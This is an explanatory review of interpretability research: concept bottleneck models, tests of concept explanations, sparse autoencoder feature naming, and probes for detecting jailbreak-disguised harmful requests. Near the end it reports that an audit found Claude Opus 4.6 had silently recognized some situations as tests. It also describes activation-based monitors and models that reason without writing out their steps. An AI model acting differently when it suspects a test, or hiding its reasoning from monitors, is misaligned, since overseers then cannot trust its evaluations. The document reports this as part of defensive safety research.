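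The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* argues that showing how a method can mislead people is not enough reason to abandon it if it does more good than harm overall. It notes that SHAP recovers the exact shape of each feature's effect in linear and additive models, where features do not interact. To see that shape, a reader has to plot the scores of many cases against the feature's values, because each score gives only one point on the curve. The post also claims that different methods usually give a coherent picture, but it bases this on its author's experience. It concedes that nobody has a representative sample of real uses from which to measure the overall benefit.

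In the watermark experiment, the importance maps looked alike whether or not a network had learned the shortcut, but a direct test showed which networks had learned it. When Clark and colleagues ran the networks on images where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 for networks trained with the misleading watermark and stayed at 0.89 for those trained with a balanced one.

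Running the model on altered inputs can't answer questions about the world. A hospital could delete asthma from a patient's record and correctly find that the model then predicts a higher risk of death. To learn whether asthma patients can safely go home, the hospital would need evidence about what happens to them without intensive care.

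## Do named concepts make better features than words?

A concept is a more abstract feature than a word, and a text can express it in many ways. In restaurant reviews, concepts include food, service and noise. If a diner writes "we had to shout across the table", an explanation made of single words can only score words like "shout" and "table", while an explanation made of concepts can give noise a single score, however the diner described it. Concepts also recur more often than words, so someone who learns how much noise matters to a model can apply that to the next review, much as the students in Hase and Bansal's experiment could reuse what they learned about a census column.

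### From text to concepts to prediction

In a concept bottleneck model, named concepts are the only route from the input to the output. Koh and colleagues introduced the design for images in 2020. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, describe its two parts. A concept encoder g turns the input x into a list of concept scores, and a task predictor f, usually a linear model, turns those scores into a prediction:

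y = f(g(x))

Suppose the review is "Superb ramen and a lovely room, but our waiter was rude and we had to shout across the table." With invented numbers, a model that starts from 3.0 stars might treat it like this:

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution in stars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food | +1 | 0.9 | +0.9 |
| Service | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Ambiance | +1 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Quietness | −1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

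The contributions add 0.5, so the model predicts 3.5 stars. Each contribution is the concept's weight times its score, which equals the concept's Shapley value if the baseline score is zero.

Readers can also correct the scores. If the encoder misread a joke about the waiter, a reader could change service from −1 to +1, and the prediction would rise to 4.5 stars.

The contributions are exact because the concept scores are the predictor's actual inputs. But the contributions explain only how the scores lead to the prediction, not why service scored −1. The encoder that produced this score may be as hard to follow as any other neural network.

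### Concepts that a language model proposes and scores

The first concept bottleneck models needed people to choose the concepts and label every training example with them. *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 for both tasks. Its text bottleneck model starts with no concepts and can add one in each of 30 rounds.

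In each round, the software looks for texts with similar concept scores that the model predicts badly. For example, a three-star review and a five-star review might both praise the food and the atmosphere, while only the three-star review complains about a short menu. The software gives these texts to GPT-4, which proposes a concept that would separate them, in this case "menu variety". The software keeps the concept if it improves predictions on a sample of the training data.

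To score a text, GPT-4 answers a question about each concept, such as how a review describes the variety of the menu. "Wide variety" becomes +1 and "low variety" becomes −1. Reviews that don't mention the menu and reviews that are unclear about it both get 0, so a reader can't tell them apart by score. GPT-4 also picks out a passage to support each answer, though the answer may not have depended on it. A linear model then learns a weight for each concept.

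Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, used the answers to yes-or-no questions as features for predicting people's brain responses to language. With few questions, these features did significantly better than an established interpretable method. *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2024) gives an example. If the questions are whether a text is about AI, sports or food, "Apple is a technology company" becomes the list 1, 0, 0. Asking a large language model every question about every text is slow and expensive, so the paper uses a smaller model trained to answer them.

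### What the restriction costs in accuracy

Ludan and colleagues compared their text bottleneck model with a version of GPT-3.5 they had trained to predict labels directly. On three sentiment datasets, the bottleneck model averaged 89.6 percent accuracy and GPT-3.5 averaged 90.0 percent. On six other tasks, the averages were 74.5 and 82.3 percent. The gap was widest for detecting fake news, at 75.5 against 95.0 percent. The true loss of accuracy from using concepts may be larger, because the concept scores came from GPT-4, a stronger model than GPT-3.5.

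In *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*, Wang, Xu and Yang (2026) tested ten tasks and proposed a stricter way to choose features. Their method gives a language model pairs of similar texts with opposite labels and prompts it to suggest features that separate them. Some of these features are rules about wording that software can check, such as whether an article contains a final game score, and others require a judgment about meaning. Two language models from different companies then apply each feature's definition separately, and the method keeps the feature only if they largely agree.

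The table gives balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 50 percent. The hotel reviews are the set of genuine and fake reviews in which the word "Chicago" is a sign of a fake.

| Features | Ten tasks, average | Sports news | Sarcasm | Hotel reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single words | 65.8% | 82.0% | 57.0% | 74.0% |
| Text bottleneck concepts | 70.7% | 98.0% | 70.5% | 60.5% |
| Features screened for agreement | 70.8% | 88.5% | 57.5% | 60.0% |
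| Unrestricted embedding | 78.2% | 98.0% | 68.0% | 86.0% |

Each task used as many single words as screened features, and the screened features did better on eight of the ten tasks. On hotel reviews, however, 22 words beat 22 screened features by 14 points. The signs of a fake review are probably too scattered and too odd for a language model to find by comparing pairs of reviews. The results come from one split of 1,000 texts per task, so differences of a few points mean little.

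Another approach builds the concepts into a language model as individual neurons that feed directly into the output. Unlike the features that sparse autoencoders find, these neurons have names from the start. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) points out that text bottleneck models need several GPT-4 queries for every text, which limited Ludan and colleagues' tests to small samples. The paper reports text classification accuracy that is competitive with unrestricted models and sometimes better.

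### Do people decide better when they see concepts?

Bogani and colleagues tested this in two studies. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were genuine or fraudulent, with the help of concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, 342 people identified two species of sparrow from photographs, with the help of concepts such as "striped chest". Each model used six concepts and correctly classified 8 of the 10 cases each person saw.

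| Help | Emails | Birds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's label | 81% | 79% |
| The label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Overall, people who saw concepts did not do significantly better than people who saw only the label. But when the model misjudged an email, people who saw the label and concepts were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people who saw only the label (p = .047). This is a better result than LIME's highlighted words achieved in Chen and colleagues' study of biographies. However, none of Bogani and colleagues' participants saw highlighted words, so their studies can't show that concepts work better than highlighted words.

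People who could change the concepts were more likely to change those the model had detected wrongly, as the designers intended. For the birds, they changed 33 percent of the wrongly detected concepts and 5 percent of the correctly detected ones. For the emails, the figures were 22 and 9 percent. About a third of participants in each study never changed anything. Among the rest, accuracy on birds rose to 86 percent, significantly better than with the label alone (p = .049), but accuracy on emails did not improve. People who chose to make changes may have been more motivated, though that would probably have raised accuracy on emails too.

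Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts help when the task is hard and the concepts are easy to check. People can agree more easily on whether a bird has a striped chest than on whether an email creates time pressure. But the two studies also differed in other ways, including how familiar the task was, so we can't tell which difference mattered. People who had changed concepts were less inclined than people who saw only labels to agree that the model could outperform a novice, perhaps because they had seen its mistakes.

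### When a concept restates the answer

A concept can be easy to understand and still explain little. On the sports-news task, the text bottleneck model used the concept "mention of athlete or sports team". The concept's scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the correct labels, and the concept alone achieved a balanced accuracy of 97.2 percent, almost as high as the whole model's. Saying that an article is about sports because it mentions athletes doesn't explain how the language model determined that it mentions them.

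Ludan and colleagues call this leakage, and judged that 15 percent of their concepts had it. Wang and colleagues found a concept with a correlation above 0.6 in four of the ten text bottleneck models. Dropping such concepts is one remedy. Wang and colleagues' method also accepts a feature only if it improves on the predictions from the features already chosen, so a second feature that restates the label would add nothing. None of the method's features had a correlation above 0.59, and human raters judged that they revealed less of the answer on all ten tasks.

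### When the score carries more than its name

Other researchers use "leakage" for a different fault, in which a concept's score contains information that its name doesn't mention. Suppose a model predicts gender from photographs and gives "young" a score of 0.6 for young women and 0.7 for young men. A reader would take both scores to mean "probably young", but the predictor can use the small difference to tell men from women.

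Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, devised a test for this in image models. It ranks the concepts by how closely their true values correlate with the label, starting with the weakest. For the m weakest concepts, it trains one classifier on the true values and another on the model's scores. Concepts that barely relate to the label should predict it badly, so if the model's scores do much better than the true values, they must contain something extra. With k concepts, the measure is

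leakage = (1 / kZ) × Σ max(gap(m), 0)

where gap(m) is the second classifier's F1 minus the first's, and Z scales the result so that its maximum is 1.

They tested this on photographs of celebrities, with 39 concepts such as hair color and glasses. Leakage was 0.41 for a model trained on human labels for the concepts and ranged from 0.42 to 0.99 for four models that used other AI systems to label them. All five predicted gender with an F1 of at least 0.95, so a user could not have detected the leakage from these scores. On photographs of birds, leakage was 0.10 for the model with human labels and at most 0.02 for the others, which shows that leakage depends heavily on the data.

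Restricting scores to a few values, as text bottleneck models do with −1, 0 and +1, limits how much hidden information the scores can carry. Training the encoder and the predictor separately, as Bogani and colleagues did, should also help, because training then doesn't reward the encoder for adding hidden clues about the label to its scores.

### When the scorer misjudges the concept

Ludan and colleagues asked crowdworkers to answer the same questions as GPT-4. For the median concept, the crowdworkers and GPT-4 gave the same answer 89.3 percent of the time on restaurant reviews and 54.9 percent of the time on fake news. One of the worst concepts was "fact checking", because GPT-4 asserted that claims could be checked even though it had no outside source to check them against.

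A model can predict well even when its concept scores are wrong. Debole and colleagues had models detect a red, pill-shaped object in computer-generated pictures. They used an AI system called CLIP to judge which concepts were present, but on average only about a third of those it marked as present really were. Yet one model trained on CLIP's judgments detected the object with an F1 of 0.96. Its concept scores must have carried useful information other than what their names described.

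Sometimes the definition is at fault, because people can't agree on what it covers either. Wang and colleagues measured this with Cohen's κ, which is zero when two readers agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Here p is the share of texts on which two readers agree and e is the share expected by chance. If each reader finds irony in 10 percent of texts, they will agree on 82 percent by chance, so agreeing on 90 percent gives a κ of only 0.44.

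Wang and colleagues asked 194 people to apply the definitions from two tasks. Agreement (κ) on the text bottleneck concepts, which included "subtle irony", was 0.27 for sarcasm and 0.45 for science and technology news. It was 0.69 and 0.68 on the features that had passed the agreement test.

Much of this advantage seems to come from features that are close to being words, such as whether an article contains a final score, which any two people or programs can agree on. On science and technology news, five of the features that required a judgment about meaning had enough human ratings to analyze separately. Their κ was 0.75 between language models but 0.39 between people, no better than for the text bottleneck concepts. If two scorers' errors were independent and equally common, a κ of 0.7 would mean each was wrong on at most (1 − √0.7) / 2, or about 8 percent, of texts. The gap between models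 and people suggests that the models' errors are not independent, and that models from different companies can share an interpretation that people don't.

Clear features can also miss what makes a text sarcastic, which may be why the screened features were much worse at detecting sarcasm than the vaguer concepts. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) tries a compromise for hate speech by using single adjectives as concepts, because language models are good at judging how well an adjective fits a text.

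### Missing and overlapping concepts

An incomplete list of concepts makes the listed ones look responsible for the effects of the missing ones. If "menu variety" is missing but explains the difference between a three-star and a five-star review, a model has to predict that difference from the food or the service, or fail to predict it. In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues propose adding important concepts that the model can identify until the set is complete.

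If a model limited to a list of concepts is much less accurate than an unrestricted model, that is a sign that the list is missing something, as with the hotel reviews, but similar accuracy doesn't prove that the list is complete. Debole and colleagues note that a long list can support accurate predictions even when the concepts are meaningless or random, because more scores leave more room for leakage. Adding concepts until accuracy stops rising could therefore hide the fact that the list is incomplete.

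Concepts can also overlap. Ludan and colleagues found that 25 percent of their concepts repeated others, and a model can divide weight arbitrarily between such concepts, just as it can between two columns that record the same income. Some overlap reflects a real correlation, since restaurants with good food often have good service. Debole and colleagues therefore check how well each concept's score predicts the other concepts and compare that with how well the true values predict one another.

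They also measured how much each score reflected only one concept, on a scale from 0 to 1. On celebrity photographs, the model trained on human labels got 0.74, and the other four got between 0.21 and 0.39. In the models that relied on CLIP, "smiling", "goatee" and "no beard" were among the most mixed-up concepts. Someone who corrected the "smiling" score in such a model might unknowingly change its information about facial hair.

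### Using concepts to explain another model

Sankaran distinguishes interpretable models, which are designed to be easy to describe accurately, from techniques for explaining other models. Concept bottleneck models are interpretable, at least in the step from concepts to prediction. But many people want to explain an existing model that takes text directly as input. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) points out that the concepts researchers discover in such a model may not be part of how it makes decisions. A score for a concept such as "service" is then an estimate, and researchers need something to check it against.

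For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews to change what they said about the food, service, ambiance or noise while keeping everything else the same. For example, "excellent lobster" might become "terrible lobster" in a review that still praised the decor and complained about the waiter. Other workers checked the edits and gave each version a star rating. The resulting dataset contains 15,089 texts.

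If x is a review and x′ is the same review with one concept changed, the effect of the change on a model N is

effect = N(x′) − N(x)

An explanation method has to estimate this effect without seeing x′, and its error is the distance between the estimate and the real effect. The table shows the average effect of changing a concept from negative to positive, in stars:

| Concept | On people's ratings | On BERT's ratings |
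| --- | --- | --- |
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The order is the same, but service affected BERT much more than it affected people. A faithful explanation of BERT should therefore put the effect of service at about 1.4 stars, even though 1.0 would better describe its effect on diners.

Abraham and colleagues found that a very simple method did better than most of the others they tested, including a version of Shapley values for concepts. To estimate the effect of bad food, the simple method finds another review that describes the food as bad but matches the original on the other concepts, runs the model on it and compares the two outputs. The comparison between methods was somewhat uneven, because this one used predicted labels for all four concepts and took the change to estimate as an input, while several others did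 not. But it needed no access to the inside of the model, so it would be easy to use in practice.

### Simulated applicants and patients

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue in *LIBERTy* that CEBaB is too simple because its reviews are short and it has only four concepts. They also object that an edited review shows what a crowdworker thinks would change, which may differ from what the diner would have written. They instead simulate the whole process that produces a text.

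For job applications, Toker and colleagues use formulas to generate an applicant's characteristics, such as education and work experience, some of which depend on others. GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from these characteristics, a template and some invented personal details. To test the effect of one characteristic, the software changes it, recalculates everything that depends on it, and has GPT-4o write a new statement with the same template and details. The team did the same for posts describing symptoms and for interviews with nurses about violence at work. The texts average more than 300 words.

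Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. The best was another form of matching, which uses a model trained on the same task to find the real text most similar to the original among those with the desired change. It put the effects of two changes in the right order 74 percent of the time. Asking a language model to edit the text did so 49 percent of the time, about the same as guessing, although earlier research had found it better than matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that it did well there because language models are good at imitating human edits, which CEBaB uses as its ground truth. Their test may instead favor matching, because the texts it searches come from the same simulation.

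For three cases, Toker and colleagues also list the three concepts that each of several methods ranked highest. The best matching method found the true top three only in the disease-detection case, and the other methods listed never did. When GPT-4o judged job applicants, the concepts with the largest effects were work experience, education and race. The best matching method listed education, work experience and age, and the editing method listed education, work experience and socioeconomic status, so an auditor who relied on either list would have missed race.

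Even the correct list would need careful reading, because changing one characteristic in the simulation can change others. Gender, for example, affects an applicant's quality only through concepts such as education and work experience. A large effect for gender could therefore arise because GPT-4o responded to a weaker education, even if it would have treated a man and a woman with the same record alike.

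## Can features found inside a language model be trusted once they are named?

Toker and colleagues chose concepts such as race and education before measuring how much each one affected GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder finds features before anyone names them. It is a network trained to rewrite a language model's internal activity as a short list of active features, drawn from a set of many thousands. A person or another language model then names each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. This can turn up features that nobody would have thought to list. But the name is a guess from examples, and a reader who sees "doubt: +0.3" usually has little else to judge the feature by.

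### How an autoencoder finds features

A transformer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, at each token and layer. Individual units of the network, called neurons, often seem to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction across many neurons.

An autoencoder looks for those directions. Given an activation x, it calculates a strength fᵢ for each of m features, sets negative strengths to zero, and rebuilds x from the features' directions dᵢ and a constant c:

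x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Training makes this total as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first part is the error in rebuilding x. The second is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its size. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy x by mixing all its features at once. Some versions penalize the number of active features instead of their strength, and others keep only the strongest few. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used 64 features for each number in the activation and kept the 32 strongest for each token. For their largest model, that meant 262,144 features in total.

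This objective doesn't measure whether the features are meaningful. Researchers still hope they will be, because each token should involve only a few of the many things a language model can represent.

To name a feature, researchers typically show a language model some texts that activate the feature strongly, others that activate it weakly and others that don't activate it. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) describe this procedure in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. The language model writes a short description of the feature, then uses it to predict how strongly the feature responds to other texts. More accurate predictions give the description a higher score.

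### Measuring a feature's importance

A feature can be very active without affecting the output. To measure its importance by removal, software subtracts fᵢdᵢ from the activation, lets the model continue from there, and compares the outputs. This takes a separate run for every feature, and even a short conversation can have thousands of feature activations. A cheaper estimate multiplies the feature's strength by the gradient of the output y:

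fᵢ × ∂y/∂fᵢ

One backward calculation through the network gives the gradients for all the features. Suppose the "doubt" feature has a strength of 4 and a gradient of 0.1, so its estimated importance is 0.4. If the output responds less to it at low strengths, removing it might change the output by only 0.25. Integrated gradients would correct this by adding up the gradients at every strength from 0 to 4.

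Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, apply the same multiplication to the links between features. (They are unrelated to the graphs of generated sentences described earlier.) The researchers replace parts of the model with transcoders, a variant of the autoencoder that predicts a component's output from its input. They also hold the attention weights fixed for a given prompt. One feature's influence on the next is then linear, so strength times gradient gives the first feature's exact contribution within the replacement model. In a well-known graph for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features named for Texas lead to the answer "Austin".

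The arithmetic is exact only for the replacement model. Anything the transcoders fail to reproduce appears in the graph as an unnamed error term, and the graph doesn't explain why the attention weights had the values they did. Someone also has to name the features before anyone can read "Texas" in the graph.

### A feature called "doubt"

Here is an invented example of how a name can mislead. A feature is active on 1,000 of the million tokens in a collection of texts. The twenty strongest cases are all phrases like "I'm not sure that's right", so a language model names it "doubt". Someone then checks every token:

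| | Expresses doubt | Doesn't express doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature active | 600 | 400 |
| Feature silent | 3,000 | 996,000 |

The 400 cases in the top right are polite requests, such as "Could you pass the salt?" The name's precision, the share of active tokens that it describes correctly, is 600/1,000, or 60 percent. Its recall, the share of all expressions of doubt on which the feature is active, is 600/3,600, or 17 percent.

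Because the feature has low precision, a high importance score for "doubt" in a cautious answer may mean that the model was responding to politeness. The feature also has low recall, so an engineer who assumes that a text contains no doubt whenever the feature is inactive will overlook five out of six expressions of doubt.

A common test would miss most of this. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini describes what activates a neuron, then uses the description to sort 20 new examples, 10 active and 10 silent. Given "doubt", it would correctly sort about 6 of the active examples. It would also correctly sort nearly all the silent ones, because only 0.3 percent of silent tokens express doubt. The name would score about 80 percent, despite a recall of 17 percent. The score could be even higher if the polite requests activate the feature only weakly, because the test favors strongly active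 examples.

The neurons in *Sparse Transformer*, a model that allows only a few to be active at once, averaged 86.6 percent on this test, compared with 60.5 percent for those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. This is good evidence that the sparse neurons are easier to describe, but it gives little information about how many relevant tokens their descriptions miss.

### Names that fail on other texts

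Which examples activate a feature most depends on the texts researchers search. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that neuron 221 in BERT's last layer seemed to respond to song titles in one dataset. When they searched 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, the sentences that activated the neuron most had nothing to do with song titles. They attribute such illusions partly to the narrow range of sentences in any one dataset, and recommend testing on several.

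Even within a dataset, the examples that activate a feature most strongly can be unrepresentative. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham and colleagues (2023) found that feature names scored significantly lower when tested only on random fragments of text than when the test also included the strongest examples. The autoencoder's features still scored better than the alternatives they tried, especially in early layers.

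*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied two stricter tests to descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The first checked whether a neuron was active on all the texts that referred to the described concept and on no others. The second checked, by intervening on the neuron, whether the model used it to carry that concept. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described. Because the study tested neurons rather than autoencoder features, the result is stronger evidence about the naming method than about autoencoders.

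### Why a feature can be silent where its name applies

Autoencoders also have a recall problem, meaning that a feature can fail to activate on some inputs that fit its name. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin and colleagues, 2024), which studied features for the first letter of a word, traces this to the penalty for using features. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, gives the example of a "starts with S" feature that might be active on 95 percent of words that start with S and inactive on an arbitrary 5 percent.

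Suppose one of the missing words is "snake". The model represents it as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the letter S and one for snakes. An autoencoder with a separate feature for each direction needs a strength of 1 on both, so the penalty is 2λ. If the snake feature instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can rebuild the activation alone with a strength of √2, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. Both versions rebuild the activation perfectly, so training favors the second. The "starts with S" feature then doesn't activate on "snake", though the model still represents the letter. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and prove that it lowers the training total whenever one feature occurs only in the presence of another.

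To find the gap, someone has to check words that start with S but don't activate the feature. More examples that do activate it wouldn't help, because the name is right for all of them. In the invented example, many of the 3,000 missed expressions of doubt could activate narrower features instead, such as one for medical uncertainty. An explanation might then list "medical uncertainty" and omit "doubt", and a reader could wrongly conclude that the general concept played no part.

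Larger autoencoders may recover some of these lost features. Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compared autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features. Many features from the small autoencoders reappeared in all the larger ones, although many researchers had believed that features split into different ones as autoencoders grow. Sufficiently large autoencoders learned both broad features and the narrower ones that belong to them. The tests used two embedding models, which don't generate text. Finding the same feature repeatedly also doesn't show that its name is correct.

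### Good names for a network that has learned nothing

Heap and colleagues asked whether high scores for feature names show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. They trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random parameters. A further control gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared, so no feature could respond consistently to a word.

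Llama 3.1 named 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each name to predict whether marked tokens in a text had activated the feature. In the largest models, trained and random networks had similar scores, while the control scored close to chance. The difference between trained and random networks was clearer in the smallest models.

In trained models, features from later layers tended to respond to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In random networks, many features in every layer responded to only one or a few tokens. A random network still passes along information about which word it received, so a feature name like "the word 'bank'" can be accurate even though the network is useless at predicting text. An accurate name therefore doesn't show that the network does anything with the word. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing autoencoders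 with random networks and measuring how abstract their features are. They also note that autoencoders trained on chess models had found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones, so the problem may be worse for language, where single words already carry meaning.

A sparse autoencoder can also reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four designs on artificial data with known true features. Three of the designs found only 7 to 9 percent of those features while accounting for about 71 percent of the variation in the data.

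Average scores can also obscure the most important features. Smith and colleagues imagine an autoencoder in which a few features reconstruct the whole activation and the rest respond only to particular pairs of words. With 131,072 features and an activation of 3,584 numbers, 97 percent of the features could have excellent names while the other 3 percent, which nobody could interpret, carried all the information. They recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

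### Naming features by what they do

All these names describe when a feature is active, but what the feature adds may matter more for explaining an output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 that makes the model more likely to write "John", both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention "John". The neuron seems to mix computer security with the Bible when judged by its inputs, but its output is simple. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases.

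This is part of a wider challenge to autoencoders. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's own neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) goes further, arguing that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. Almost no neurons in the last layer of a famous image model seemed interpretable, but 99 to 100 percent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in the model's size or training data. If this holds for language models generally, researchers could explain them directly through their neurons and avoid the errors autoencoders introduce when they reconstruct activations.

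Researchers would still have to name the neurons. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second use involving tornadoes, which a name based on typical cases would leave out. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum user testingthewaters (2026) replies that interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate surprising behavior in new situations, so it matters a lot which prompts researchers test. Bolukbasi and colleagues found something similar five years earlier.

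### Detecting something already known

Features with imperfect names might still be useful. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in a project reported in March 2025. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's refusals). They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

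A linear probe, an ordinary linear classifier that uses the whole activation, did better on the new prompts than classifiers built from autoencoder features, with an AUC of 0.999. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a classifier that used only a few meaningful features should have been less likely to pick up accidental patterns. The best single feature couldn't fit the training data well. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

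Part of the reason is that the autoencoder discards information. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations did almost as well as before on familiar prompts, but its AUC on new prompts fell by 0.04 to 0.05. Smith and colleagues couldn't determine the rest of the reason. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoder may have failed to find those concepts. They decided to make autoencoder research a lower priority, though they didn't consider the method useless.

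Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found much the same across many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Classifiers built on autoencoder features did worse on average than logistic regression in every type of setting they tried. Adding such classifiers to a collection of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recall that early results often looked promising until they compared them with a strong enough simple method. Some earlier studies had reported successes, including one in which features helped remove bias from a classifier, but each examined a single case in detail, and their comparisons varied in rigor.

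These experiments test whether features help detect something people have already defined and labeled. A linear probe has an advantage here because it learns from the labels, while an autoencoder has to find its features without them. It was still reasonable to expect a good set of features to include one for harmful intent, or something close to it.

### Finding something nobody was looking for

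Autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues in one way, by exposing a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless ones included questions, so a classifier could have scored well by checking for questions. The researchers cleaned up the data before training the linear probe, so the autoencoder probably contributed to the probe's success.

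Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that predicted whether sentences were grammatical about as well as a dataset's official labels did, which exposed how many of those labels were wrong. They also showed that researchers could find such problems with simpler tools, for example by training a linear probe and reading the texts it responds to most strongly. Smith and colleagues think this would have worked for the question marks too, though they aren't sure they would have noticed them otherwise.

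*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses autoencoders mainly for discovery. For example, to find out what makes people click on headlines, the method trains an autoencoder on embeddings of the headlines, selects features that predict clicks, and has a language model name them. A feature might be named "mentions being surprised or shocked". In another 2025 paper, Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. That would reconcile these results with the failures at detection.

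A bad name does less damage when researchers use a feature only to suggest a hypothesis, because they can test the hypothesis without the feature. For example, they can have people or a language model mark which new headlines mention surprise, then check whether those headlines get more clicks. If they do, it doesn't matter whether the original feature missed most mentions of surprise. An explanation of a model's output can't be tested without the feature, because the claim is about the feature itself. If an explanation attributes a cautious answer to a "doubt" feature and that name is wrong, the explanation is wrong too, even if doubt often leads to cautious answers.

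### What researchers use now

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from reverse-engineering whole models to solving particular safety problems. Anthropic continued to use autoencoders. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), its researchers look for features that are active when a model behaves in a worrying way, then use them to monitor other conversations or build attribution graphs. They complain that a short conversation can produce millions of feature activations, many of them "boring" because they concern syntax or particular words.

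One experiment described there averages the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. In one turn, a model had said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it was 95. The most active ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, but the most active averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn 77 percent of the time. But they were less specific. The judge picked the right turn out of ten 74 percent of the time using averaged features, compared with 95 percent using ordinary ones.

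Another approach doesn't use a fixed list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in ordinary prose and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that prose. A description can fit a single case, so nobody has to find one name for everything that activates a feature.

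But training rewards only how accurately the activation is rebuilt, not whether the description is true or even readable. The words could carry information to the second copy that they don't convey to a person, as with leakage in concept bottleneck models. In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions did become more informative during training. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they indicated that the model had recognized some situations as tests without saying so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods before relying on them.

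Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's team has also turned away from its long-term goal of breaking models down into interpretable parts and now prioritizes safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people may catch fewer issues by reading what a model writes. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
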